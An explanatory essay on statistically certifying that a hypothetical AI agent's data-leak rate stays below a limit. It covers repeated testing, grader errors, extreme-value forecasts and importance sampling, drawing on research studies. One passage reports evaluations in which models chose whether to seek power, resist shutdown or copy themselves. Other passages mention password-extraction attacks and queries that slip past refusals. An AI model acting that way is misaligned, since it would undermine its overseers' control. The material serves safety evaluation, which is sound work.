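In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao find that a system with some failures can sometimes justify more confidence than one with none, presumably because the failures show that the tests can detect them. The developer of the invented agent could get some of this reassurance more safely by planting known leaks among the test records and checking that its graders find them.

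### Testing until something passes

A 5% chance of false certification applies to one test of one candidate. Each time a developer rejects a candidate, trains another and tests again, there is another chance of error. If ten candidates are all just over the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. With a weaker test of only 313 prompts, a candidate that fails on one in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of passing, and the probability that at least one of two such candidates passes is 93%.

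The developer can correct for this by deciding in advance how many candidates it may test and dividing the 5% among them. With ten candidates, each may have only a 0.5% chance of false certification. The invented agent would then need about 1.06 billion clean tasks per candidate instead of 600 million. If the developer uses the same tasks each time, it will also tend to fix the failures it has seen, and later candidates may pass only because of those fixes.

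Deciding when to stop based on the results has a similar effect, even with a single candidate. Suppose the developer plans to stop at 599 million tasks if there have been no leaks, at 949 million if there has been one, at 1.26 billion if there have been two, and at 1.55 billion if there have been three. Each stopping point comes from the Clopper–Pearson calculation and has a 5% chance of error by itself. An agent just over the limit would have almost an 11% chance of passing at one of them.

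*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) avoids this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals built so that there is a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true rate. The developer can then stop testing at any time and the stated confidence is still correct, but the intervals are somewhat wider, so the test takes longer.

### Mistakes in grading

At this scale, the grader that checks whether each task ended in a leak will usually be software, often another language model. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tasks, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms in a month of 10 million tasks. If one task in a million ends in a leak, there will be about ten leaks that month, or 1,000 false alarms for each leak. For an agent exactly at its limit of 5 leaks per billion tasks, there will be about 200,000 false alarms for each leak.

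A person can check the flagged tasks, but a test of 600 million tasks would flag about 600,000. At two minutes each, checking them would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. A second automatic grader would greatly reduce the number of tasks to check if it made different mistakes from the first, but that is doubtful if both are language models.

Missed leaks are more dangerous because nobody reviews the tasks in which they occur. If the grader detects a share s of leaks, the upper bound after a clean test rises from 3 ÷ n to 3 ÷ (s × n). With a grader that detects 80% of leaks, the developer needs 750 million clean tasks. The developer must know s to make this correction, but can measure it only on kinds of leak that are already known. If the grader cannot recognise one kind of leak at all, even a billion clean results would give no evidence of how often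 that kind occurs.

Some results are hard to grade even for a careful person. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that braking was necessary, so the assessor has to work out what would have happened without it. If the invented agent's monitor blocks an email, a reviewer has the same difficulty deciding whether the block prevented a leak or stopped a legitimate message. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that the assessor judges these cases correctly.

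### Reducing the part that needs testing

Testing is inefficient partly because most tasks could never have caused the failure. If the developer can prove that, it needs to test only the rest. Suppose all possible failures lie within a fraction w of tasks. To show that the overall rate is below a limit p, the failure rate within that fraction has to be below p ÷ w, so the number of clean tests needed falls from 3 ÷ p to

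3w ÷ p.

In Ray and Thakkar's example, a program with a limit of one failure in a billion runs would normally need 3 billion runs without a failure to show that it meets the limit. Proving the program correct for all but a thousandth of its inputs, weighted by how often they occur, reduces this to 3 million. Proving it for all but a millionth reduces it to 3,000.

Their software, DiSE, combines the two methods. It tries to prove that all inputs in a group will give the same result, and tests random inputs from the groups where it cannot. It calculated the exact rate for 59 of 126 small benchmark programs. It handles programs that use simple integer arithmetic, so a developer could not apply it to a language model.

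It might still be possible to prove some properties of the software around the model. If permissions ensure that only one task in 1,000 can send customer records outside the company, the invented agent needs 600,000 clean tests on those tasks instead of 600 million on all tasks. Ordinary traffic contains only 10,000 such tasks a month, so waiting for them would still take five years. Generating them directly would be faster, but they have to resemble the ones that customers would send.

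The proof also depends on how customers use the agent. If the share of tasks that can send records outside the company rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the overall bound becomes ten times higher. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof may contain a mistake, and that the formal description it applies to may not match the real software and its surroundings.

Testing the agent's layers separately is limited by the same shortage of cases. The monitor may miss no more than 1 in 200 of the errors that get past the permission check. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs to see the monitor catch about 600 such errors without missing any. The agent produces ten a month, so collecting them would again take five years unless the developer creates the errors on purpose.

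## Can the worst failures be forecast from milder ones?

A developer who only counts leaks ignores much of what a test could show. Two tasks may both finish without a leak even though one had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking and the other 1 in a trillion. If the developer can measure how close each test task came to failing, the near misses may indicate how bad the worst of 10 million tasks will be. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues developed a method for making this forecast when failures are too rare to appear in a test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) says that replaying past conversations also "loses resolution" for such rare failures.

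### From near misses to a forecast

The method relies on each input's elicitation probability p, the chance that the input produces the unwanted behaviour, which is often small but not zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The model's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but sampling 10,000 replies to each request produced at least one harmful reply for 74% of them.

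The developer starts by estimating p for each of m test inputs, drawn from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. Each p is then converted to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score is easier to extrapolate than a probability because it has no upper limit, while a probability cannot go above 1. The score is −2.6 when p is one in a million, 0.4 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 99%.

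Next, the developer ranks the scores and estimates how rare each one is. The i-th highest of m scores gets the share S = i ÷ (m + 1), the estimated fraction of all inputs that score at least as high. Through the ten highest scores the developer fits a straight line,

ln S = aψ + b.

The riskiest of n inputs should have roughly the score that one input in n exceeds. Setting S to 1 ÷ n and solving for the score gives

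ψ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a,

and p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

Suppose the developer of the invented agent estimates the chance of a leak for 999 ordinary tasks. The highest is 1 in 100,000, the tenth-highest is 1 in a million, and the eight between them lie on a straight line. The estimated shares are then 1 in 1,000 for the highest and 1 in 100 for the tenth, so a is −12.63 and b is −37.77. Extending the line gives:

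| Share of tasks at least this risky | −ln p | Score ψ | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 11.5 | −2.44 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.6 | −2.26 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.0 | −2.08 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.7 | −1.90 | 1 in 780 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.6 | −1.71 | 1 in 260 |

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of tasks multiplies −ln p by five-sixths. The riskiest of a month's 10 million tasks would have a 1 in 260 chance of a leak, nearly 400 times the highest chance in the test.

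### Why a straight line?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, such as the highest flood in a century. According to its central theorem, the highest of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution as the number of draws grows, under fairly general conditions. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding x is

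S(x) = 1 − e^(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, the inner term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε for any tiny ε. So S(x) is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x. If the maximum of many scores follows a Gumbel distribution, the top of the scores themselves has the same straight tail.

The theorem does not establish which of the three families applies. If the distribution is not Gumbel, the tail is either heavier than the line or has a ceiling. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution by analogy with training. When developers train a language model for longer, the logarithm of its average error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing used, and that error is also measured as −ln p. Drawing more inputs and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation,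 so −ln p for the riskiest input might fall in the same way. This is a reasonable guess, but it does not prove that the distribution is Gumbel. The theorem also does not establish how many inputs are needed for the line to be a good approximation.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) provides some independent support for the guess. Zhou measured the toxicity of four open models' replies to 30,000 prompts each and estimated the tail index, which is zero for a Gumbel-type tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with a ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, the index was between −0.18 and zero for all four models. For the two largest models, the 95% interval was entirely below zero, which suggests a ceiling and would make a straight-line forecast too high. The support is indirect because Zhou scored single replies instead of elicitation probabilities and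 used a slightly different scale.

Zhou also found that small samples can easily mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The pilot had passed a standard check of how well the curve fitted. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes about 1,570 extreme scores from each, or some 31,400 prompts. Ten points that appear to lie on a straight line are therefore weak evidence that the rest of the tail follows that line.

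### Three measures of risk

*Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n inputs, which is 1 in 260 in the example. It matters most when someone could find the riskiest input and use it repeatedly, such as a request that reliably gets past a chatbot's refusals.

*Behaviour frequency* is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The developer starts from the threshold and reads the share off the same line. In the example, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 gives a share of one task in 630,000, or about 16 tasks a month.

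Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, is the most relevant measure for the hypothetical agent. Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw a failure probability for each future input, using the measured values for ordinary inputs and the fitted line for inputs rarer than any in the test, and then combine these probabilities. In the example, the riskiest 1% of tasks would cause about 0.6 leaks a month on average, which means a 46% chance of at least one. The riskiest task contributes only 0.004 of those 0.6 leaks. Most of the rest come from tens of thousands of tasks that each have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak, so a developer who looked only for especially dangerous tasks would miss most of the risk.

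### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiment tested requests for dangerous information. For each of 19 chemical and biological topics, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that lacked the usual refusals. They put these queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all now outdated. They divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then used a test set to forecast the worst-query risk of each deployment set and compared the forecast with the true value. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test scores instead of just the top ten.

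The forecast's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal fit. The forecast's average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

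The forecasts varied widely in accuracy, with 72% falling within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer with a single forecast would not know which group it belonged to.

The advantage over the log-normal fit was larger for the other two measures. Forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal fit. Forecasts of aggregate risk, which used 1,000 queries to predict deployments of up to 500,000, were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5.

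As a substitute for harm, most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. This probability can be computed in a single pass through the model, but it excludes replies that give the same information in other words. The researchers therefore repeated the test on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling at least 100 replies to each query and checking them for a key term. The error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude for deployments of up to 10,000 queries. Assuming that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47. Part of the improvement must come from the larger probabilities in this experiment, which leave less room for error before they reach 1.

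To test ordinary use, Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. This is only modest evidence about agents, because answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what an agent does with real tools.

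### Why forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum showed mathematically that part of the error is noise from the choice of test inputs. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but its actual rarity varies by chance and, on a logarithmic scale, is greater on average. The fitted scores therefore tend to rise too fast with rarity, which tends to make the forecast too high. Even if the true tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times the size of the test set, the average forecast would suit a deployment 4.6 times as large as the real one. At the invented agent's ratio of 10,000, their formula gives about 20 times. In the worked example, the forecast would then be just over 1% when the true worst-query risk is 0.4%.

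This bias would help explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. A developer can remove it exactly by adjusting the rarity assigned to each score, but the noise remains. With 44 test inputs and a deployment of 891, a rule that uses only the ten highest scores, and shifts and scales with them, could reduce the squared noise by at most about half.

The forecast can also be wrong because the tail curves. It is too low if the scores rise faster with rarity than the fitted line, and too high if they level off. Fitting the line to more than ten scores reduces the noise, but the additional scores are less extreme and may follow a different slope.

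The most dangerous error arises when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. If a kind of input makes up a fraction ε of the total, the chance that m test inputs miss it and n deployment inputs include it is

(1 − ε)^m × (1 − (1 − ε)^n).

Suppose one in 100,000 of the invented agent's tasks involves merging two customers' accounts, and each merge has a 10% chance of causing a leak. A test of 999 tasks has a 99% chance of including no merges, but a month of use would include about 100 and produce about ten leaks. Even if the line fitted the other tasks well, it would not predict these leaks.

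Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive words. For each of the eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

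These factors overstate the usual error, since they come from the deployment size at which each model did worst and from test sets of only 44 prompts. But larger test sets did not consistently make the forecasts more accurate. For the smallest Qwen3 model and a similar score, with deployments always ten times the size of the test set, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Because the error can go in either direction, a developer can't assume that the method errs on the safe side.

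### Training the model to be forecastable

If a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no method can forecast the rare behaviour well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model to make its rare behaviour easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

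A model can become easier to forecast by getting worse. In one early run, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method prevents this by using only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

The researchers tested forecast training in two artificial settings. In the first, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. Forecast training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, or the typical error by a factor of roughly eight. Training the model directly to keep the password, or correcting its forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In the second setting, a simulated agent crossed a grid in which 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. Forecast training reduced the squared error by a factor of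 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance, which reduced it by a factor of 15. Forecast training did better only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards, reducing the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

The researchers' first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts improved the forecasts, but the models collapsed. In the ones they checked, most replies to ordinary prompts consisted of asterisks. A version designed to change the model as little as possible left it answering 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. It reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a little under half.

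This idea is promising but far from supporting a release decision. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, and every language-model score depended on a single word or word fragment. Training also requires risk scores for collections as large as the simulated deployments, so it saves effort only if the developer later needs many forecasts from small test sets. A risk score also becomes less trustworthy once a developer has trained against it, because the model may learn to fail in ways the score does not measure. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards. Any developer who used the method would need a similar check.

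### Using a forecast in a release decision

For the invented agent, even measuring the elicitation probabilities would be difficult. If a task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak, the developer would have to run it about a million times to see ten leaks. Doing this for all 999 tasks would take about a billion runs, more than the 600 million tasks without a leak that would show directly that the agent meets its limit. The developer could save many runs by dropping tasks that are clearly not among the ten riskiest. The shortcut of computing the probability of one fixed sentence is less useful for an agent, which can leak a record through many sequences of tool calls. Importance sampling can produce the estimates with fewer runs, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using such estimates in the forecast.

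Suppose the developer manages it and gets the forecast in the worked example, 0.6 leaks a month from the riskiest 1% of tasks. The limit of 5 leaks per billion tasks allows 0.05 a month, so the forecast is 12 times the limit. But forecasts of aggregate risk were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, so the agent might still be within its limit. A forecast of 0.05 would be just as inconclusive. To allow for an error of a factor of 20, the developer would want a forecast below 0.0025 leaks a month, and a quarter or so of forecasts may be wrong by a much larger factor.

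The example also extrapolates further than anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set, while the invented agent's deployment is 10,000 times the size. They expect the method to work at larger scales because the line has to extend only slightly further on a logarithmic plot. However, a rare kind of input can appear at any point along that line. The forecast also has no uncertainty range, so it cannot replace an upper confidence bound.

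The forecast can still be a good reason to delay a release. The 999 test tasks in the example would probably finish without a leak, so a developer who only counted leaks would see no cause for concern. The forecast would give the developer reason to study the ten riskiest tasks and perhaps fix them. Before relying on the forecast, the developer should test the method on existing data, for example by using 1,000 of 100,000 scored tasks to forecast the highest score among the rest. If the method fails that test, the developer should not trust it for 10 million tasks.

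The nearest evidence on whether forecasts can reliably compare two candidate versions is only mildly encouraging, even though some errors might cancel in a comparison. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose which of two models would, on a fixed budget, write the query with the higher elicitation probability. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. A forecast might therefore detect an update that makes the agent hundreds of times more dangerous, but probably not one that doubles its leak rate.

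### Inputs unlike any in the test

These forecasts assume that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Small differences between them can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them better at eliciting harmful replies. For one request, rewording raised the chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. They could still forecast the worst case among unseen requests from the same collection, but this was much easier than forecasting a month of real use, because the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the test set and contained rewordings of the same requests.

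When Schwarzer and Niekum tested on only the mildest family of prompts in the password game and deployed on the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training on the same mismatch corrected this almost completely, but required samples of the deployment prompts, which a developer facing an unforeseen change would not have.

They also prove that two collections of inputs can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different extremes. Suppose customers start sending the invented agent two tasks a month of a new kind, each with a 50% chance of a leak. An overall comparison of test tasks with real ones would be unlikely to detect two tasks in 10 million. Yet those two tasks would cause one leak a month on average, 20 times the limit.

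A developer can allow for a milder mismatch between the test and actual use by forecasting for more tasks. If tasks above any given high level of risk are at most ten times as common in use as in the test, forecasting for 100 million tasks instead of 10 million is enough. In the worked example, this raises the worst-query risk from 0.4% to 1%. However, the factor of ten is hard to justify, and no factor is large enough for a kind of task that the test could never have included. When the developer gives the agent a new tool, the developer has to score tasks that use the tool before any forecast can cover them.

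## Can rare failures be made common and then reweighted?

To forecast the chance of a leak on the riskiest of 10 million tasks, the developer of the hypothetical agent has to estimate the chance of a leak on each test task, which could take about a million runs per task. *Importance sampling* can reduce the number of runs. The developer runs an altered version of the agent that leaks often, then corrects for the alteration by counting each leak as a small fraction of one.

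### How the correction works

Suppose an agent sends a record to either the right person or the wrong one. The original agent chooses the wrong person in one run in a million, and the altered version does so in half its runs. Each mistake by the altered version gets a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.5, or two millionths. In 1,000 runs it makes about 500 mistakes, whose weights add up to about 0.001. Dividing by the number of runs gives about one in a million, which matches the original agent's failure rate. The typical error of this estimate is about 3%, and reaching the same precision with the original agent would take about a billion runs.

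In general, write p(y) for the probability that the original produces an output y, and q(y) for the probability that the altered version does. After N runs of the altered version,

estimate = (sum of p(y) ÷ q(y) over the runs that failed) ÷ N.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The altered version produces a failure y with probability q(y), and each occurrence counts for p(y) ÷ q(y), so y contributes q(y) × p(y) ÷ q(y) = p(y) on average, the same as it contributes to the original's failure rate. The altered version must be able to produce every failure that the original can. Otherwise the estimate leaves some failures out, no matter how many runs the developer does.

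An unbiased estimate can still be wrong almost every time. Suppose the original agent leaks by email in 5 runs in 10 million and through a shared file equally often. The altered version leaks by email in half its runs but through a shared file in only one in 100,000. An email leak then has a weight of one millionth, while a shared-file leak has a weight of 0.05, which is 50,000 times as large. In 99% of tests with 1,000 runs, no shared-file leak appears, and the estimate is about 0.5 in a million, half the true rate. These tests show no sign of the error, because all the leaks in them have the same weight. In most of the remaining 1%, one shared-file leak appears and the estimate jumps to about 50 in a million.

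Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two causes of error. Write r for the altered version's failure rate, and D for the variance of the weights among its failures, divided by the square of their average. The squared error, relative to the square of the true rate, averages

(1 − r + D) ÷ (rN).

In the first example, r is a half and D is zero, so 1,000 runs give a squared relative error of 0.001, or a typical error of 3% of the true rate. With two routes, D is about 12,500 and the typical error is five times the true rate. Reducing it to 3% would take 25 million runs. An ideal altered version would fail every time, with each kind of failure in the same proportion as in the original. One run would then give the exact failure rate, but nobody could build this version without already knowing that rate.

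### Unusual inputs and unlucky samples

A failure rate of one in a million can arise in two ways. One task in a million might cause a leak every time, or every task might cause a leak in one run out of a million. In the first case, repeating ordinary tasks would reveal nothing, so the developer has to search for unusual tasks. In the second, the developer can use any task but has to search among the agent's possible responses to it. A real agent probably has both problems.

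*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early attempt to measure rare outputs of language models by importance sampling. It estimated how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose their most likely next token. The inputs were unusual, consisting of random strings of tokens of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code. Wu and Hilton picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

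Two of the methods used importance sampling. One chose each input token separately, favouring those that pushed the model towards the target. The other changed an input one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens that worked together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

A third method split the model's final internal state into two parts and, treating the parts as independent, paired the first part from each input with the second part from every other input. This turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones without searching for inputs that produced the target. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than fitting a bell curve, which barely improved on a constant guess.

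This ranking depends on a correction that a developer could not make, because it requires knowing the true probabilities. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero, for which Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is undefined, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* replaces the rule with one that can score a zero. On the same test, both forms of importance sampling frequently gave zero for the rarest events. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest events.

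Importance sampling fails in this way because it has to find examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, yet the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They also point out that any red-team method can become a form of importance sampling if the tester can calculate how much more often the method tries each input than ordinary use would. That calculation was easy for random strings, but for customers' emails the developer would need a model of what customers write.

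### Reaching a rare event in steps

*Multilevel splitting* replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score s that shows how close a sample is to failure. If failure means reaching a score of L₃, and L₁ and L₂ are lower levels, then

P(s ≥ L₃) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₃ given s ≥ L₂).

The tester starts with, say, 1,000 samples, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and copies them until there are 1,000 again. The tester then makes small random changes to the copies, without letting any fall below the level already reached, and repeats the process at the next level. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine levels, multiplying the nine fractions gives a probability of one in a billion.

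Small random changes are hard to make to text, because replacing even one word can be a large change. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* therefore changes the model's internal activations instead. Its method was less biased than recombination, and more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models under a score that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally. Recombination scored better when underestimates were penalized more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a system might prefer overestimates, though they could also block a safe one.

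The splitting method has to assume a distribution for the activations, and its estimate is wrong if that assumption is wrong. This happened with random hexadecimal strings, where the method sometimes gave far too low a probability.

### Rare responses to one request

For a fixed request, the altered version is another language model, so the weight p(y) ÷ q(y) is a product over the tokens in y. Each token's factor is the probability the original model gives it divided by the probability the altered model gives it.

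Angell and colleagues created their altered models by shifting internal activations. They could limit the weights by blending the altered model's probabilities with the original's. If 10% of the blend comes from the original, no token can multiply a sample's weight by more than ten. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach matching estimates, and it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

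They had only 10,000 plain samples per request, so they could not check probabilities much smaller than 1 in 10,000. Even a reference estimate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. For one request, they report a probability of 5 in a trillion. This may be right, but the method would also give a very low estimate if it had missed the main way the model produces harmful replies.

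Yang and colleagues went much further by choosing events whose probabilities they could check. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often while penalising it for departing from the original. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen token somewhere in the output.

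A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token at each step. The researchers could therefore add up their chosen token's probabilities along each run until it appeared, and learn something even from runs in which it never did. With about a million runs, they estimated the probability of their rarest event, roughly one in a billion, with a standard error of 1.3%. Counting appearances would have taken about 100 billion runs to get within 10%. The importance sampling method did not add up probabilities in this way.

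For 50-token GPT-2 outputs and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 runs of the altered model were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain sampling needed about 92 million runs. Including the time to train the altered model, computing time fell from 25 days to 37 minutes. For events in this range, the average reduction was more than 800-fold at each output length and accuracy the researchers compared.

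The remaining error would matter for a release decision. With 128 runs per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of 15 of the true rate. If the invented agent's estimated leak rate were 5 in a billion, exactly its limit, errors of up to that size would mean the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 74 in a billion.

Events that required three words were harder, and the method reduced computing by at most 35-fold when the words had to appear in a set order and 11-fold when any order would do. The drop is partly because these events were more common, so plain sampling needs less computing to estimate them. But the rarest of them also took 1,152 and 4,096 runs, compared with about 350 for much rarer single tokens in outputs of the same length. For a three-word event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, training the altered model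 used more computing than it saved.

Yang and colleagues also found that average squared error, a common way to score estimates, can make poor estimates look good. An estimate can be at most 100% too low but thousands of times too high, so overestimates can raise the average far more than underestimates. By this measure, the method's largest improvement over plain sampling appeared to be on the event it estimated worst, because its estimates for that event were too low.

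### Sampling without an altered model

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses Markov chain sampling. The method starts with an ordinary reply, cuts it at a random point and has the model finish it again. It then keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours higher scores. Over many repetitions, rare replies become more common, and reweighting recovers their original probabilities. The method needs a graded score but no access to the model's parameters, so an outside auditor could use it through a public interface.

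Dorman and colleagues applied it to a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and estimated how often its text would be very hard to read. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could reach. They had no independent check on the lowest estimates, some of which changed by nearly their full value when the chains ran twice as long. The search also revealed how the model failed. Many of the "difficult" stories were one syllable repeated dozens of times, which a readability formula treats as a very long word.

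Yang and colleagues tried this method on five of their events. It gave good estimates for the two most common, the rarer of which had a probability of about 1 in 87,000. It never produced the other three, which had probabilities of 1 in 560,000 or less, even with 1.38 times the computing budget of Iterative Unalignment. Yang and colleagues did not tune the method's settings for each event, so its developers might have got better results.

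*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) also samples only from the original model, but devotes more of the budget to beginnings that look likely to lead to the event. It is difficult to do this without neglecting the others. Yang and colleagues tested a related technique that did slightly worse than plain sampling, because copies of a few promising beginnings displaced the rest.

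| Method | What it needs | Rarest event checked |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Model parameters and the probability of each input | About 1 in 1 billion, but many estimates were zero |
| Multilevel splitting (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*) | Model parameters, a graded score and an assumed distribution of activations | About 1 in 1 billion |
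| Activation-based altered models (Angell and colleagues) | Model parameters, example failures and a judge | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Markov chain sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Completions and a graded score | About 1 in 87,000 |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model parameters and a training signal related to the event | About 1 in 1 billion |

Estimates as low as one in a billion have been checked only for the appearance of a single token. Nobody has a similar shortcut for calculating the probability of a data leak, so checking such a low estimate directly would take the enormous number of ordinary samples that importance sampling is meant to avoid. A developer could check the method on a more common kind of leak, but this would not show that it works for rarer ones.

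### Applying this to an agent

Iterative Unalignment used 38,400 runs to train each altered model, plus about 1,100 for an estimate within a factor of ten. If the same counts held for the invented agent, 999 test tasks would take about 39 million runs instead of a billion.

Length is the main reason to doubt that they would carry over. Yang and colleagues tested outputs of 10 to 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that do not reason before answering. The invented agent might write 4,000 tokens over 20 tool calls. Suppose the altered version makes every token in one kind of leak 1% less likely than the original does. The weight of that leak would be about 1.7 after 50 tokens, but about 300 quadrillion after 4,000. Replies from tools and simulated users don't affect the weight, because they have the same probabilities in both versions, but any hidden reasoning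 does. An altered version that differed from the original at only a few crucial steps would help, if the developer knew which steps those were.

Importance sampling does not reduce the error from grading mistakes either. In the first example, a harmless run has a weight of about 2, while a leak has a weight of two millionths. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, the estimate rises on average from one in a million to about one in 1,000, just as it would in a plain test. These mistakes are easy to find, because a person needs to check only the flagged runs with unusually large weights.

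A high estimate is much better evidence than a low one, so importance sampling can justify stopping a release more easily than approving one. Weights cannot be negative and the estimate equals the true rate on average, so it exceeds 20 times that rate at most 5% of the time. If the developer grades every run correctly and gets an estimate above 100 in a billion, it can be 95% confident that the agent exceeds its limit of 5 in a billion, however badly it chose the altered version. No similar rule applies to low estimates, because the altered version may hardly ever produce the agent's most common kind of leak. A long plain test without failures is less efficient, but it puts an upper bound on the total rate of every kind of leak the grader can recognise, including kinds that nobody thought to look for.

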